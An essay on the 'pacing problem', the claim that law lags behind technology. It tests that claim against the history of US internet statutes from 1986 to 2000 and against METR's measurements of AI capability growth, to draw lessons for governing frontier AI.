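# Slow Law and Fast Technology: What the Record of Internet Law Suggests for Governing Frontier AI

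## The claim that law lags behind technology

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws meant to govern it. People have made this claim about railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, and it is now a common premise in arguments about frontier AI models, which are among the most capable of their time. Proponents usually argue that digital technology changes over months while legislatures take years, so the understanding of the technology behind a law is out of date by the time the law comes into force. They conclude that governments must plan for a permanent gap.

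People who agree that law lags behind technology disagree about how to respond. Some want broad rules early, some want informal guidance that officials can revise quickly, and some are happy for the law to stay behind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, repeated the claim in 2026 while calling for slower development. The claim can support all of these positions because it does not specify which law is late or the two dates between which to measure the delay.

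### From "cultural lag" to the "pacing problem"

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea its first systematic form in *Social Change* (1922). He divided culture into a material part (tools, machines, buildings) and an "adaptive" part, the customs, institutions and laws through which people adjust to it. He argued that the material part tends to change first, and called the delay before the rest catches up "cultural lag". One of his main examples was industrial accidents. By about 1870 factory machinery was injuring American workers in large numbers, but courts still judged their claims under rules that had developed around small workshops. States began to replace those rules with compensation schemes only around 1910. Legislatures took about forty years to respond mostly for reasons other than the speed of invention, since the machines injured workers in much the same way in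 1900 as in 1870.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, apply this Collingridge dilemma to AI and treat the pacing problem as compounding it. A faster legislature would have shortened Ogburn's lag, but it still would not know in a technology's first year what the technology will do in its tenth. Waiting gives lawmakers more information but lets the technology become entrenched, so some of the delay that critics count as failure may be reasonable. Carvão and colleagues also warn that detailed mandates for an emerging technology can freeze early assumptions into law.

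The computer industry brought exponential growth into the argument. In 2009 Larry Downes, an American writer on internet business, proposed a "law of disruption", which holds that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Two years later the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues helped establish the phrase "pacing problem" with a volume of essays on emerging technologies. Marchant's complaint covered legislation, agency rules and judicial review. This version is more pessimistic than Ogburn's, in which the lag could close given time, because the gap only widens if technology changes exponentially and law only linearly.

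Adam Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem and the Future of Technology Regulation*, agrees that the gap is growing and gives three causes. First, the components of digital products keep getting cheaper, and inventors keep combining them. The price of carrying internet data fell from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to $0.02 in 2017, halving roughly every 14 months. Second, users adopt new services so quickly that politicians find it hard to take them away. Third, American government has become slower because the build-up of old laws makes it less able to adapt. Thierer, who favours light regulation, welcomes much of this and speaks of a "pacing benefit", since old rules that fall behind cannot hold back useful inventions. For the harms that do need oversight, he recommends "soft law", such as standards, agency guidance and industry best practices.

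The dates weaken Thierer's antitrust example. He argues that after the US Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1998, the market moved so fast that the rival browsers Firefox and Chrome made the case moot. But Microsoft and the department settled in November 2001, before Firefox 1.0 appeared in 2004 and Chrome in 2008, and Microsoft was still under the settlement's restrictions when both were released. The law itself was not behind either, since the department relied on the Sherman Act of 1890, which covered browser software without amendment. If anything lagged, it was enforcement, measured from complaint to remedy. Thierer also holds that the pacing problem makes objections to soft law increasingly irrelevant. This does not follow, because the speed of technology does not answer the objection that firms can ignore guidance.

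### How laws are made, and how long each kind takes

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, a member introduces a bill, a committee usually studies and amends it, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. If a bill has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, its supporters have to reintroduce it in the next one. Successful bills on contested subjects often take several attempts, but the process has no minimum length. A member introduced the final version of the USA PATRIOT Act on 23 October 2001 and the president signed it three days later, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the text. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took 51 months from proposal to adoption and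 another 25 before it applied.

Many statutes leave the details to rulemaking, in which an agency uses powers granted by the statute to write binding rules. In the United States, the agency must usually publish a draft, take public comments (commonly for 30 to 60 days), respond to the significant ones and publish a final rule, which opponents can then challenge in court. Finishing within a year is fast. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that significant workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. An agency can skip the comment stage in an emergency, and it can issue non-binding guidance in weeks.

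Courts make law while settling disputes, so somebody has to sue first. A judge can order a temporary halt within days, but a full civil trial in a US federal court commonly comes two or three years after filing, and an appeal can add a year or more. The ruling binds the parties and, if it comes from a higher court, the courts below. The great advantage of courts is that they can apply existing law to a new technology without waiting for new legislation. But the judge hears mainly from the parties, who may poorly represent everyone else the ruling will affect.

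An executive order takes weeks or months to draft, but it can take effect the day the president signs it, without a vote or public comment. It directs federal agencies and can apply to private firms only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. A later president can revoke it just as quickly.

The round figure of 36 months in the standard illustration of the pacing problem is therefore reasonable for a contested statute. It is far too long for an executive order and may be too short for a statute whose details depend on rulemaking.

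### How developers build and release a frontier model

A law may apply at any stage of a frontier model's development, and the choice of stage changes the measured lag. The developer first gathers a very large body of text, code and images. It then trains the model for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts what comes next in the data. The number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, is the model's training compute. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results a computer or a person can grade, and tests it for ability and for dangerous behaviour. Staff often use a model inside the company before its public release, to write software and run experiments, some of which help to build the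 next model. Release usually means access through an app or a paid connection, which the company can later alter or shut off. Some developers instead publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall the copies. A legal duty that begins at sale therefore takes effect months after a capability first exists, and never applies to a model that the developer keeps for itself.

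### Four problems under one word

Most new technologies require no new legislation. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses notes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) that killing is murder whatever device the killer uses, and in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that an electric can opener needs no new statute. In the later article, Bennett Moses also objects to describing law and technology as being in a race, because this treats them as two objects, each at some measurable stage of progress. Bennett Moses argues instead that some technologies let people do things they could not do before, and that the new conduct then causes one or more of four legal problems.

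A new technology may require new law. Railways concentrated economic power and endangered workers and towns, but no existing rule dealt with a vehicle on a fixed track. Bennett Moses also includes laws that encourage a technology in this category, such as subsidies for railway building or the requirement that health insurers cover in vitro fertilisation. Until the new law exists, people bear the harm or go without the benefit.

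It can also be unclear how an existing law applies to a new technology. In the mid-twentieth century, lawyers asked whether data in a computer could count as "writing" under statutes that required certain contracts to be in writing. Bennett Moses calls the law uncertain when lawyers have no near-consensus on the consequences of known conduct, or when strong arguments support more than one answer. A court can settle the question without new legislation once a suitable case arises.

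A clear rule can still cover too little or too much. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a "copy" of the music on it, so manufacturers owed composers nothing. Congress changed the law the next year. The British Locomotive Act of 1865, written for heavy steam engines, set a speed limit of four miles an hour on country roads and required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle. In the 1890s the surviving restrictions also applied to light motor cars, until Parliament exempted them in 1896.

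Finally, a rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true. An old maxim gave a landowner everything above the land up to the sky, which caused no problems before people could fly. The US Supreme Court rejected the maxim in 1946, in a case about military aircraft flying low over a chicken farm.

The remedies differ by problem: quick legislation helps where law is missing, but a hasty statute can add to existing uncertainty, and an obsolete rule may need only repeal. Bennett Moses is sceptical of "technology-neutral" drafting, a popular remedy in which legislators avoid naming any device. Such drafting may treat existing technologies even-handedly, but no wording can guarantee a sensible result for conduct that nobody has yet imagined. Bennett Moses looks instead to the agencies, courts and law reform bodies that interpret and repair statutes after enactment. Their work would not show up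 in a count of out-of-date statutes.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that a capability doubles every *d* months and that a law takes *T* months from first draft to entry into force. In the meantime the capability grows by a factor of

G = 2^(T/d)

If a law takes 36 months from drafting to entry into force (*T* = 36) and the capability doubles every six months (*d* = 6), the capability doubles six times in that period and becomes 64 times as great (*G* = 64). Solving the formula for *T* gives the time available for a tolerable amount of growth, *T* = *d* × log₂*G*. A legislature that wanted the capability to grow at most fourfold between drafting and entry into force would have 2*d*, or one year.

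The best-known estimate of *d* for AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do them, and then has the AI attempt the same tasks. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A fitted curve gives the chance *p* that the model completes a task of human length *t*, and can be written as

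p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage. It is not the length of time the model runs, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and fitted the trend again. The result depends heavily on the starting year, so the table gives G for each fit. The last column is calculated from METR's 320-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, using a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year.

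| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 36 months | Horizon after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold | about 6 working weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 330-fold | about 44 working weeks |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 5,100-fold | about 14 working years |

The usual calculation, which assumes a six-month doubling, is thus close to METR's long-run trend and far below the recent ones. The larger numbers are too uncertain to rely on, because *d* is in an exponent and small errors in it change the result greatly. For the fit from 2023, METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days gives growth of anywhere from about 110-fold to 1,200-fold. METR is also running out of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on just five of those, and it warned in May 2026 that measurements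 above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Re-examinations of the trend support the doubling time more than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check did not test for the bias that would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, as it may have done. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a deeper problem with using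 task length as the unit. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold step, and how much progress a 64-fold increase represents depends on where it starts.

The sharpest challenge to applying METR's measure to real work comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares projections based on that measure with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. METR itself gives part of the explanation, which is that its tasks are self-contained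 and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are hard to grade. Which measure a legislator should prefer depends on the harm being considered. Breaking into a computer network is a long technical task with a clear test of success, much like METR's tasks, while replacing an office worker is closer to what Naam describes.

There is also evidence that *d* is shrinking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most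 of the change. Doubling the rate halves the doubling time *d*, which squares G, so 64 becomes 4,096. The comparison uses a general index of capability rather than task length, however, so its result can't go directly into the table. Outsiders also have limited means of checking it, and a government that wants to know how long it has must rely heavily on information from the companies it may regulate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

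### A rule ages only through what it depends on

Growth in a capability makes a rule outdated only if the rule depends on that capability. Suppose a rule is written when the best model has a horizon of 320 minutes, and it imposes duties on any model with a horizon above eight hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the leading model crosses that line in about 77 days. Three years later, much cheaper and weaker models have probably crossed it too, and the rule covers many models its drafters never meant to regulate. By contrast, the meaning of a rule that a company must report any death its product causes does not vary with task length. The *d* that matters for a rule is therefore the doubling time of whatever the rule refers to. As *d* grows without limit, 2^(T/d) falls to 1, which means no change.

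Many rules fall between these cases because they refer to a mechanism, meaning the software, hardware or network design that determines what people can do with a digital service. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999 that such design is itself a kind of regulation. Engineers can replace a mechanism without changing what users do, and a rule that describes the old design then no longer covers the same conduct.

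*T* is also an incomplete measure. The formula counts time only until the law takes effect, but a statute stays in force for years or decades and continues to age until somebody amends it. For a rule tied to a fast-changing quantity, the interval between amendments can matter more than the time it took to pass. *T* also varies. A disaster can shorten it enormously, usually leaving less time for thought; the PATRIOT Act passed in three days. Firms also read bills and may change their conduct before the law requires it. Finally, harm does not necessarily grow in step with capability. A model that can do tasks 64 times as long may be 64 times as dangerous, or no more dangerous, or may cross a threshold beyond which a single misuse is catastrophic.

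### Five predictions

Put this way, the argument has consequences that the record of internet and AI law can confirm or refute.

1. Rules that name a technology age fast. A rule that describes a particular device, service or technical method inherits the short doubling time of the thing it describes, and will soon cover too little or too much. Statutes full of technical description that judges still apply without strain after twenty years, and that nobody has had to amend, would count against this.

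2. General duties last longer but leave more uncertainty. A duty to take reasonable care does not mention any machine, so no change of machine makes it obsolete. The cost turns up elsewhere in Bennett Moses's list: people cannot tell what the duty requires of them until a court or an agency decides. The prediction fails if general duties date as quickly as specific ones, or if firms and judges find them easy to apply to new conduct from the start.

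3. Late rules meet entrenched interests. This comes from Collingridge, with help from the economist George Stigler, whose theory of regulation Carvão and colleagues summarise: firms with a concentrated stake in a rule have more reason to influence it than a scattered public does. Outright opposition is only one sign to look for, because an established company may prefer a costly rule that keeps newcomers out. The better evidence is in the text, in exemptions, postponed dates and duties that the largest firms already meet. Late laws that pass largely as drafted, against the wishes of the firms they bind, would be evidence the other way.

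4. Agencies, courts and executives act sooner than legislatures, with less scrutiny. They can use powers and laws that already exist, and so skip most of *T*. They also skip some of the public argument that fills it, and a successor or a higher court may undo the result. An agency that has to write a full set of binding rules is a likely exception, given how long rulemaking can take. If legislatures regularly turn out to have moved first, the slow-law argument is wrong about where the delay lies.

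5. Rules attached to slow-changing things, such as companies, payment systems and factories, hold better than rules attached to products. A chip factory takes years to build and a large data centre commonly takes more than a year, while a developer can replace a model within months. For frontier AI this is the prediction with most at stake, since a handful of companies, chip makers and data centres would give a government a small number of places at which to intervene. It depends on the activity continuing to need those places. If developers can reach the same capability with far fewer chips, or if users can get it from a model they downloaded from abroad, the rule may stay perfectly up to date and still govern very little.

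## Internet statutes written between 1986 and 2000, and how they aged

Between 1986 and 1998, when many voters had never used the internet, Congress wrote most of the statutes that still govern it. Their later history is the longest available test of the five predictions. As Congress finished them, lawyers and activists were arguing about whether statutes could work online at all.

### Could territorial law reach the internet?

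On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which included the Communications Decency Act, a ban on sending indecent material to minors online. The same day, John Perry Barlow, a founder of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, responded from Davos with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). He told governments that they had no sovereignty online, nor any "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". His argument was that governments enforce rules by acting on bodies and physical property, and cyberspace contains neither. This leaves out the users of cyberspace, who have both.

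David Johnson and David Post, two American lawyers, made the case more carefully in *Law And Borders* (1996). They argued that a border normally marks where a government has the power to enforce its rules, roughly contains the effects of what people do, identifies the population whose consent makes the rules legitimate, and notifies travellers that different rules apply. In their view, borders do none of this for a website, which is equally available everywhere. When Minnesota's attorney general claimed authority over a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans could open it, Johnson and Post replied that Singapore or Iraq could claim American sites by the same reasoning. They wanted courts to treat cyberspace as a separate place and defer to the rules its users made, except where vital outside interests were at stake. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith objected in *Against Cyberanarchy* that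 cross-border dealings had raised such conflicts long before the internet and that courts already had ways to handle them.

Johnson and Post also expected border controls on data to fail, at least in countries that wanted to take part in global commerce. China has since filtered its citizens' internet access while becoming the world's largest exporter of goods. Masaar, a digital rights group, nevertheless argues in *Law and Internet Governance* that the record vindicates the early sceptics, because national laws fit the internet badly and have often damaged users' rights. The damage is good evidence against many of those laws, but it also shows that they could reach the internet.

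Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, thought internet law should not be a separate subject. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) argued that nobody should teach a "law of the horse", because cases about horse sales, horse kicks and horse races belong to the general law of contracts and injuries. His argument relied partly on the pacing problem. He expected whatever he knew about cyberspace to be out of date "in five years (if not five months!)", which made tailoring law to it futile, and he pointed out that how the law should treat photocopiers was still unsettled. He recommended keeping general rules, making property rights clear, and letting people bargain.

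The best-known reply was Lawrence Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* (1999), which argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. Each can act on the others. A government can try to reduce smoking directly, by banning it, or indirectly, by taxing cigarettes, paying for advertisements that change attitudes, or limiting the nicotine in a cigarette. Lessig saw that engineers had chosen the internet's design, which Barlow, Johnson and Post had treated as fixed, and that law could push those engineers to choose differently.

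Lessig's example was pornography. Unlike a shopkeeper, a website could not see that a customer was a child. Lessig proposed a statute requiring browser makers to offer a "kids mode" that would signal to a site that the user was a minor, and requiring sites to block such users from adult material. Two companies made about 90% of browsers, so they were "too prominent to hide". Against Easterbrook, Lessig argued that a change in software can make a general rule stop or start working even though its text stays the same. That suggests asking of each statute what the technology made easy or hard when Congress wrote it, and what happened when that changed.

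### Stored email and the 180-day rule

Before 1986, federal wiretap law covered only "aural" interception, the capture of sounds that somebody hears, so it left email largely unprotected. Senator Patrick Leahy called the existing privacy laws "hopelessly out of date." Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) a year after members introduced the first version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* (2015).

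The part of the 1986 Electronic Communications Privacy Act that has aged worst deals with messages held by a provider. Police need a warrant based on probable cause to obtain an email that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. For older email, they can use a subpoena, or a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" indicating that the message is relevant to an investigation, as long as they notify the customer at some point. In 1986 people dialled in and downloaded their mail, so a message still on the server after six months looked abandoned, "like trash on a street corner", as Representative Kevin Yoder put it in The Intercept's *Email Privacy Bill Passes House Unanimously* (2016). Orin Kerr's *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act* traces the design to a time when storage was expensive. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage, and users began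 leaving years of private correspondence on its servers.

Judges also disagreed about email that the recipient had already opened. The statute gives a message more protection if the provider holds it for "backup". One appeals court held that a copy left on the server after the user had downloaded the message was a backup. A trial court held that opened Hotmail messages were not, since the user had never downloaded them and Microsoft's copy was the only one. The same email could get different protection depending on whether the recipient's mail program downloaded it.

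The main fix to ECPA came from a fraud case, *United States v. Warshak* (2010). In 2005, federal agents used a subpoena and a court order to collect about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails. More than five years later, in December 2010, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee ruled that Warshak had a reasonable expectation of privacy in those emails, and that ECPA was unconstitutional so far as it let the government take email without a warrant. The court let the evidence stand because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith. The ruling bound only those four states, but The Century Foundation's *House Passes Bill to End Warrantless Email Surveillance* reported that by 2016 the FBI was requiring warrants for email and most providers would not hand it over without one.

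Congress never changed the text to match. Even the federal prosecutors' association, for which Cook (2015) testified, called the 180-day rule confusing. The Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for email of any age, passed the House by 419 votes to 0 in April 2016. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the bill's sponsors withdrew it from a Senate committee that June, after Senator John Cornyn proposed an amendment giving the FBI wider access to people's browsing records without a warrant. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, had already objected that it cannot obtain warrants. The House passed the bill unanimously again in the next Congress, but it did not become law. Two House members introduced the latest *Email Privacy Act* (2026) in May 2026. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026), Senator Ron Wyden, a sponsor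 of the Senate version, complained that only an appeals court decision protected old email.

### What counts as breaking into a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act became law in October 1986, the same month as ECPA. Its drafters were thinking of intruders who dialed into government or bank computers they had no right to use. The central offence is accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". This wording is not tied to any particular machine or method of entry, so judges can apply it to a stolen password in 1988 or a cloud server in 2026.

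The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covers people who "exceed" their authorised access to a computer, and the weakness of that wording appeared as computers spread. In 1996 Congress extended the act to any computer used in interstate commerce, which now means almost anything with an internet connection. An employee who checks sports scores against company policy, or a user who lies on a dating site against its terms, might then exceed authorised access. In 2008 prosecutors charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, on the theory that using a false MySpace profile to torment a teenager was a computer crime because it broke the site's terms. The jury convicted her, but the judge threw out the verdict. Appeals courts disagreed for about twenty years on whether breaking such rules counted as exceeding authorised access.

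In *Van Buren v. United States*, in June 2021, the Supreme Court settled part of what the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act means by unauthorised access. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a licence-plate database for money. The justices held by six votes to three that this was not a crime under the act, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive did not matter. Someone exceeds authorised access only by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put them off limits or only a technical barrier can. The ruling came 35 years after the act was passed, and Congress had amended the act repeatedly in the meantime without defining authorisation. Aaron's Law, a bill to narrow the act, was introduced after the programmer Aaron Swartz killed himself in 2013 while facing charges under it, but the bill did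 not pass.

### Age checks, from *Reno* to *Paxton*

The Communications Decency Act's ban on "indecent" and "patently offensive" material lasted sixteen months, until the Supreme Court struck it down in *Reno v. ACLU* in June 1997. Those terms covered much speech that adults have a right to exchange, and most websites had no affordable way to tell adults from children. Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower statute for commercial sites, but the courts blocked it for a decade and it never took effect.

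In 2023 Texas required any site where more than a third of the content was sexual material harmful to minors to verify visitors' ages, for instance from a government identity document. The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025. The majority remarked on how far the internet had changed since the earlier cases, noting that most teenagers now had phones and streaming video. Age verification had also become an ordinary commercial service.

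Cheaper age checks made the Texas law easier to defend, but they did not decide the case. The law also covered a narrower class of material than the 1996 act, and the majority applied a more lenient constitutional test, which the dissenters said contradicted the Court's precedents. In 2025 California passed a law requiring operating systems to tell apps a user's age bracket, starting in 2027. That law puts the duty on the few companies whose software sits between users and everything else, much as Lessig suggested 26 years earlier.

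### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act survived *Reno* and became far more important than the rest of the act. In May 1995 a New York judge had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. CompuServe, which did not moderate, had escaped liability in 1991. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate. Congress responded within nine months with Section 230, which forbids courts to treat an "interactive computer service" as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. The section also protects companies that remove material in good faith.

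Section 230 does not mention bulletin boards or web pages, so courts applied it to search engines, social networks and video sites without new legislation. An appeals court read it broadly in 1997, holding that it protected America Online even after the company received notice of a false post. Congress has substantially narrowed it once, in 2018, to allow more claims over sex trafficking.

It is unclear how far Section 230 protects what a company does with other people's posts. Message boards in 1996 mostly showed posts in order, whereas TikTok's software chooses each video for each viewer. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided a case about such recommendations, *Gonzalez v. Google*, without interpreting Section 230. The next year a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations could be its own speech and so not covered by Section 230. During argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch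 suggested that text written by an AI would not be covered either. Whether Section 230 has aged well depends partly on whether one likes its results, but its wording is not obsolete.

### The Digital Millennium Copyright Act

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998 describes the technology in far more detail. It shields four kinds of company from damages for their users' copyright infringement: those that carry data, keep temporary copies of it, host it, or link to it. To keep its protection, a host must promptly remove material that a copyright owner identifies in a notice. If the user sends a counter-notice, the host must restore the material in 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

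Napster appeared eight months later. Its users swapped music directly between their own computers, so there was no hosted copy to remove. When the record industry used the act's subpoena procedure to make Verizon name customers who were sharing music, an appeals court ruled in December 2003 that the procedure did not apply to a company that merely carried the data. The judges noted that Congress had shown no awareness that people might exchange files in this way. YouTube and its successors then brought hosting back, and the takedown procedure was useful again, though on a scale its drafters had hardly imagined. Google alone has handled requests covering billions of web addresses. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that the system had tilted against copyright owners, but Congress has made no major change to it.

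The same act bans people from breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Lessig had worried that such locks can stop readers from doing things that copyright law permits, such as quoting a passage, and the ban gives the locks legal backing. Congress allowed for exemptions, and every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, decides which users may break locks for lawful purposes. Exemptions lapse unless the Librarian renews them, and they don't legalise selling tools for breaking locks. The first round, in 2000, allowed two narrow uses. Later rounds added jailbreaking phones, repairing cars and tractors, and security research. After the Librarian let an exemption for unlocking mobile phones lapse in 2012, more than 100,000 people petitioned the White House, and Congress restored it in 2014. In the 2024 round the Librarian declined an exemption for testing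 generative AI systems for bias and other flaws, because the Copyright Office didn't think the ban was what hindered researchers.

### Children's privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, also enacted in October 1998, combines a fixed rule with a flexible definition. A website needs a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the site is aimed at children or its operator actually knows the user's age. The statute defines personal information by listing identifiers such as names and telephone numbers, and it lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, add any others that would allow someone to contact a specific individual.

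The FTC has used that power twice. The 2013 revision added photographs, voice recordings, location and the codes that track users between websites, to account for smartphones and targeted advertising. The 2025 revision added biometric data such as faceprints, limited how long companies may keep children's data, and gave them until April 2026 to comply with most of it. The first review began in 2010 and took just over three years. The second took almost six, from July 2019 to June 2025, and drew more than 175,000 comments at its first stage. During the second review, chatbots that talk to children became available to consumers.

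No agency can change the age cutoff of 13 or the actual-knowledge requirement, because Congress wrote both into the statute. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that would have extended protection to everyone under 17, but the House never voted on it.

### Encryption export controls, 1991 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law long treated strong encryption products as munitions, and companies needed a licence to export them. In the early 1990s, a company could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The government hoped to control encryption at a few points: the licensing office, the handful of American firms that dominated software, and, from 1993, the factory that made the Clipper chip. The chip encrypted telephone calls, and the government would keep its keys in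 escrow so that police with legal authority could listen.

A key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, all of which an attacker can try. For 40 bits, that is about 1.1 trillion. If the cost of computing halves every *d* months, the protection from one bit is lost every *d* months, so a fixed limit loses value at the same exponential rate as in the formula for *G*. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days using idle machines. The government then raised the limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to build in access for police. This made a search 65,536 times longer, enough to offset 24 years of progress if costs halve every 18 months. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000, taking less time than Doligez had needed for 40 bits three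 years earlier.

The government could have kept raising the limit on exportable encryption, but its controls could no longer stop strong encryption from spreading. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies were abroad almost at once. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters later published the program's code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Hardly anyone bought telephones with the government's Clipper chip. A survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Foreign firms could sell products that American firms were not allowed to export, so the software industry and a majority of the House backed a bill to end the controls. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption. In May 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that licensing encryption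 source code violated free speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a one-time review. For most of a decade, the controls had succeeded in giving foreign users of American browsers weak encryption by default, which presumably pleased the intelligence agencies. The weakness outlasted the policy, and in 2015 researchers showed that they could trick modern browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which many web servers still accepted. The government failed to control knowledge that anyone could copy, which is very different from the advanced AI chips whose export it now restricts.

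### Quick to pass, slow to repair

| Law | Date | Drafting style | Route of update | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECPA, stored email | 1986 | Detailed, with a 180-day line | Appeals court, 2010; company and FBI practice | Old text stands, warrants in practice |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 1986 | General ("authorization") | Amendments; Supreme Court, 2021 | In force, partly unclear |
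| Communications Decency Act, indecency rules | 1996 | Broad ban | Supreme Court, 1997 | Void; narrower state age-check laws upheld in 2025 |
| Section 230 | 1996 | General immunity | Courts; one major amendment, 2018 | In force, disputed for recommendations |
| DMCA takedown | 1998 | Detailed, by type of service | Courts | In force, little changed |
| DMCA ban on breaking locks | 1998 | Broad ban with exemptions | Review every three years | In force; next round due in 2027 |
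| Children's privacy act | 1998 | Fixed age, flexible definitions | FTC rules, 2013 and 2025 | In force, age still 13 |
| Encryption export controls | Eased in 2000 | Key length | Executive action | Light review and reporting |

Congress was rarely late with the original statute. It passed Section 230 nine months after the Prodigy ruling, and the children's privacy act four months after an FTC report on websites' data practices. This counts against the fourth prediction, that agencies and courts move before legislatures. The prediction fits later fixes better, although the courts were slow. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) lists the time from a search to the Supreme Court's ruling on it: over nine years for thermal imaging of a home, six for a GPS tracker, almost five for a phone's contents and seven for phone location records. In another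 case, about a 2019 warrant for data on every phone near a crime, the provider changed its service before the Court heard argument and could no longer answer such warrants.

Slow procedure explains some of the delay, including the FTC's six-year revision and the years litigants spent reaching the Supreme Court. It does not explain why the 180-day rule is still law. ECPA's drafters expected the statute to last a decade or perhaps two, according to Brookings, which was a good forecast, since Gmail arrived in the statute's eighteenth year. Reformers have introduced bills in every Congress for the past 15 years. The House passed one unanimously in 2016, so the time needed to draft and pass a law cannot account for the decade since. Senators disagreed about what else to attach to the bill, and *Warshak* had made reform much less urgent. Disagreement between the chambers also kept the children's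 age limit at 13. Congress passed the indecency ban promptly, but the ban was unconstitutional.

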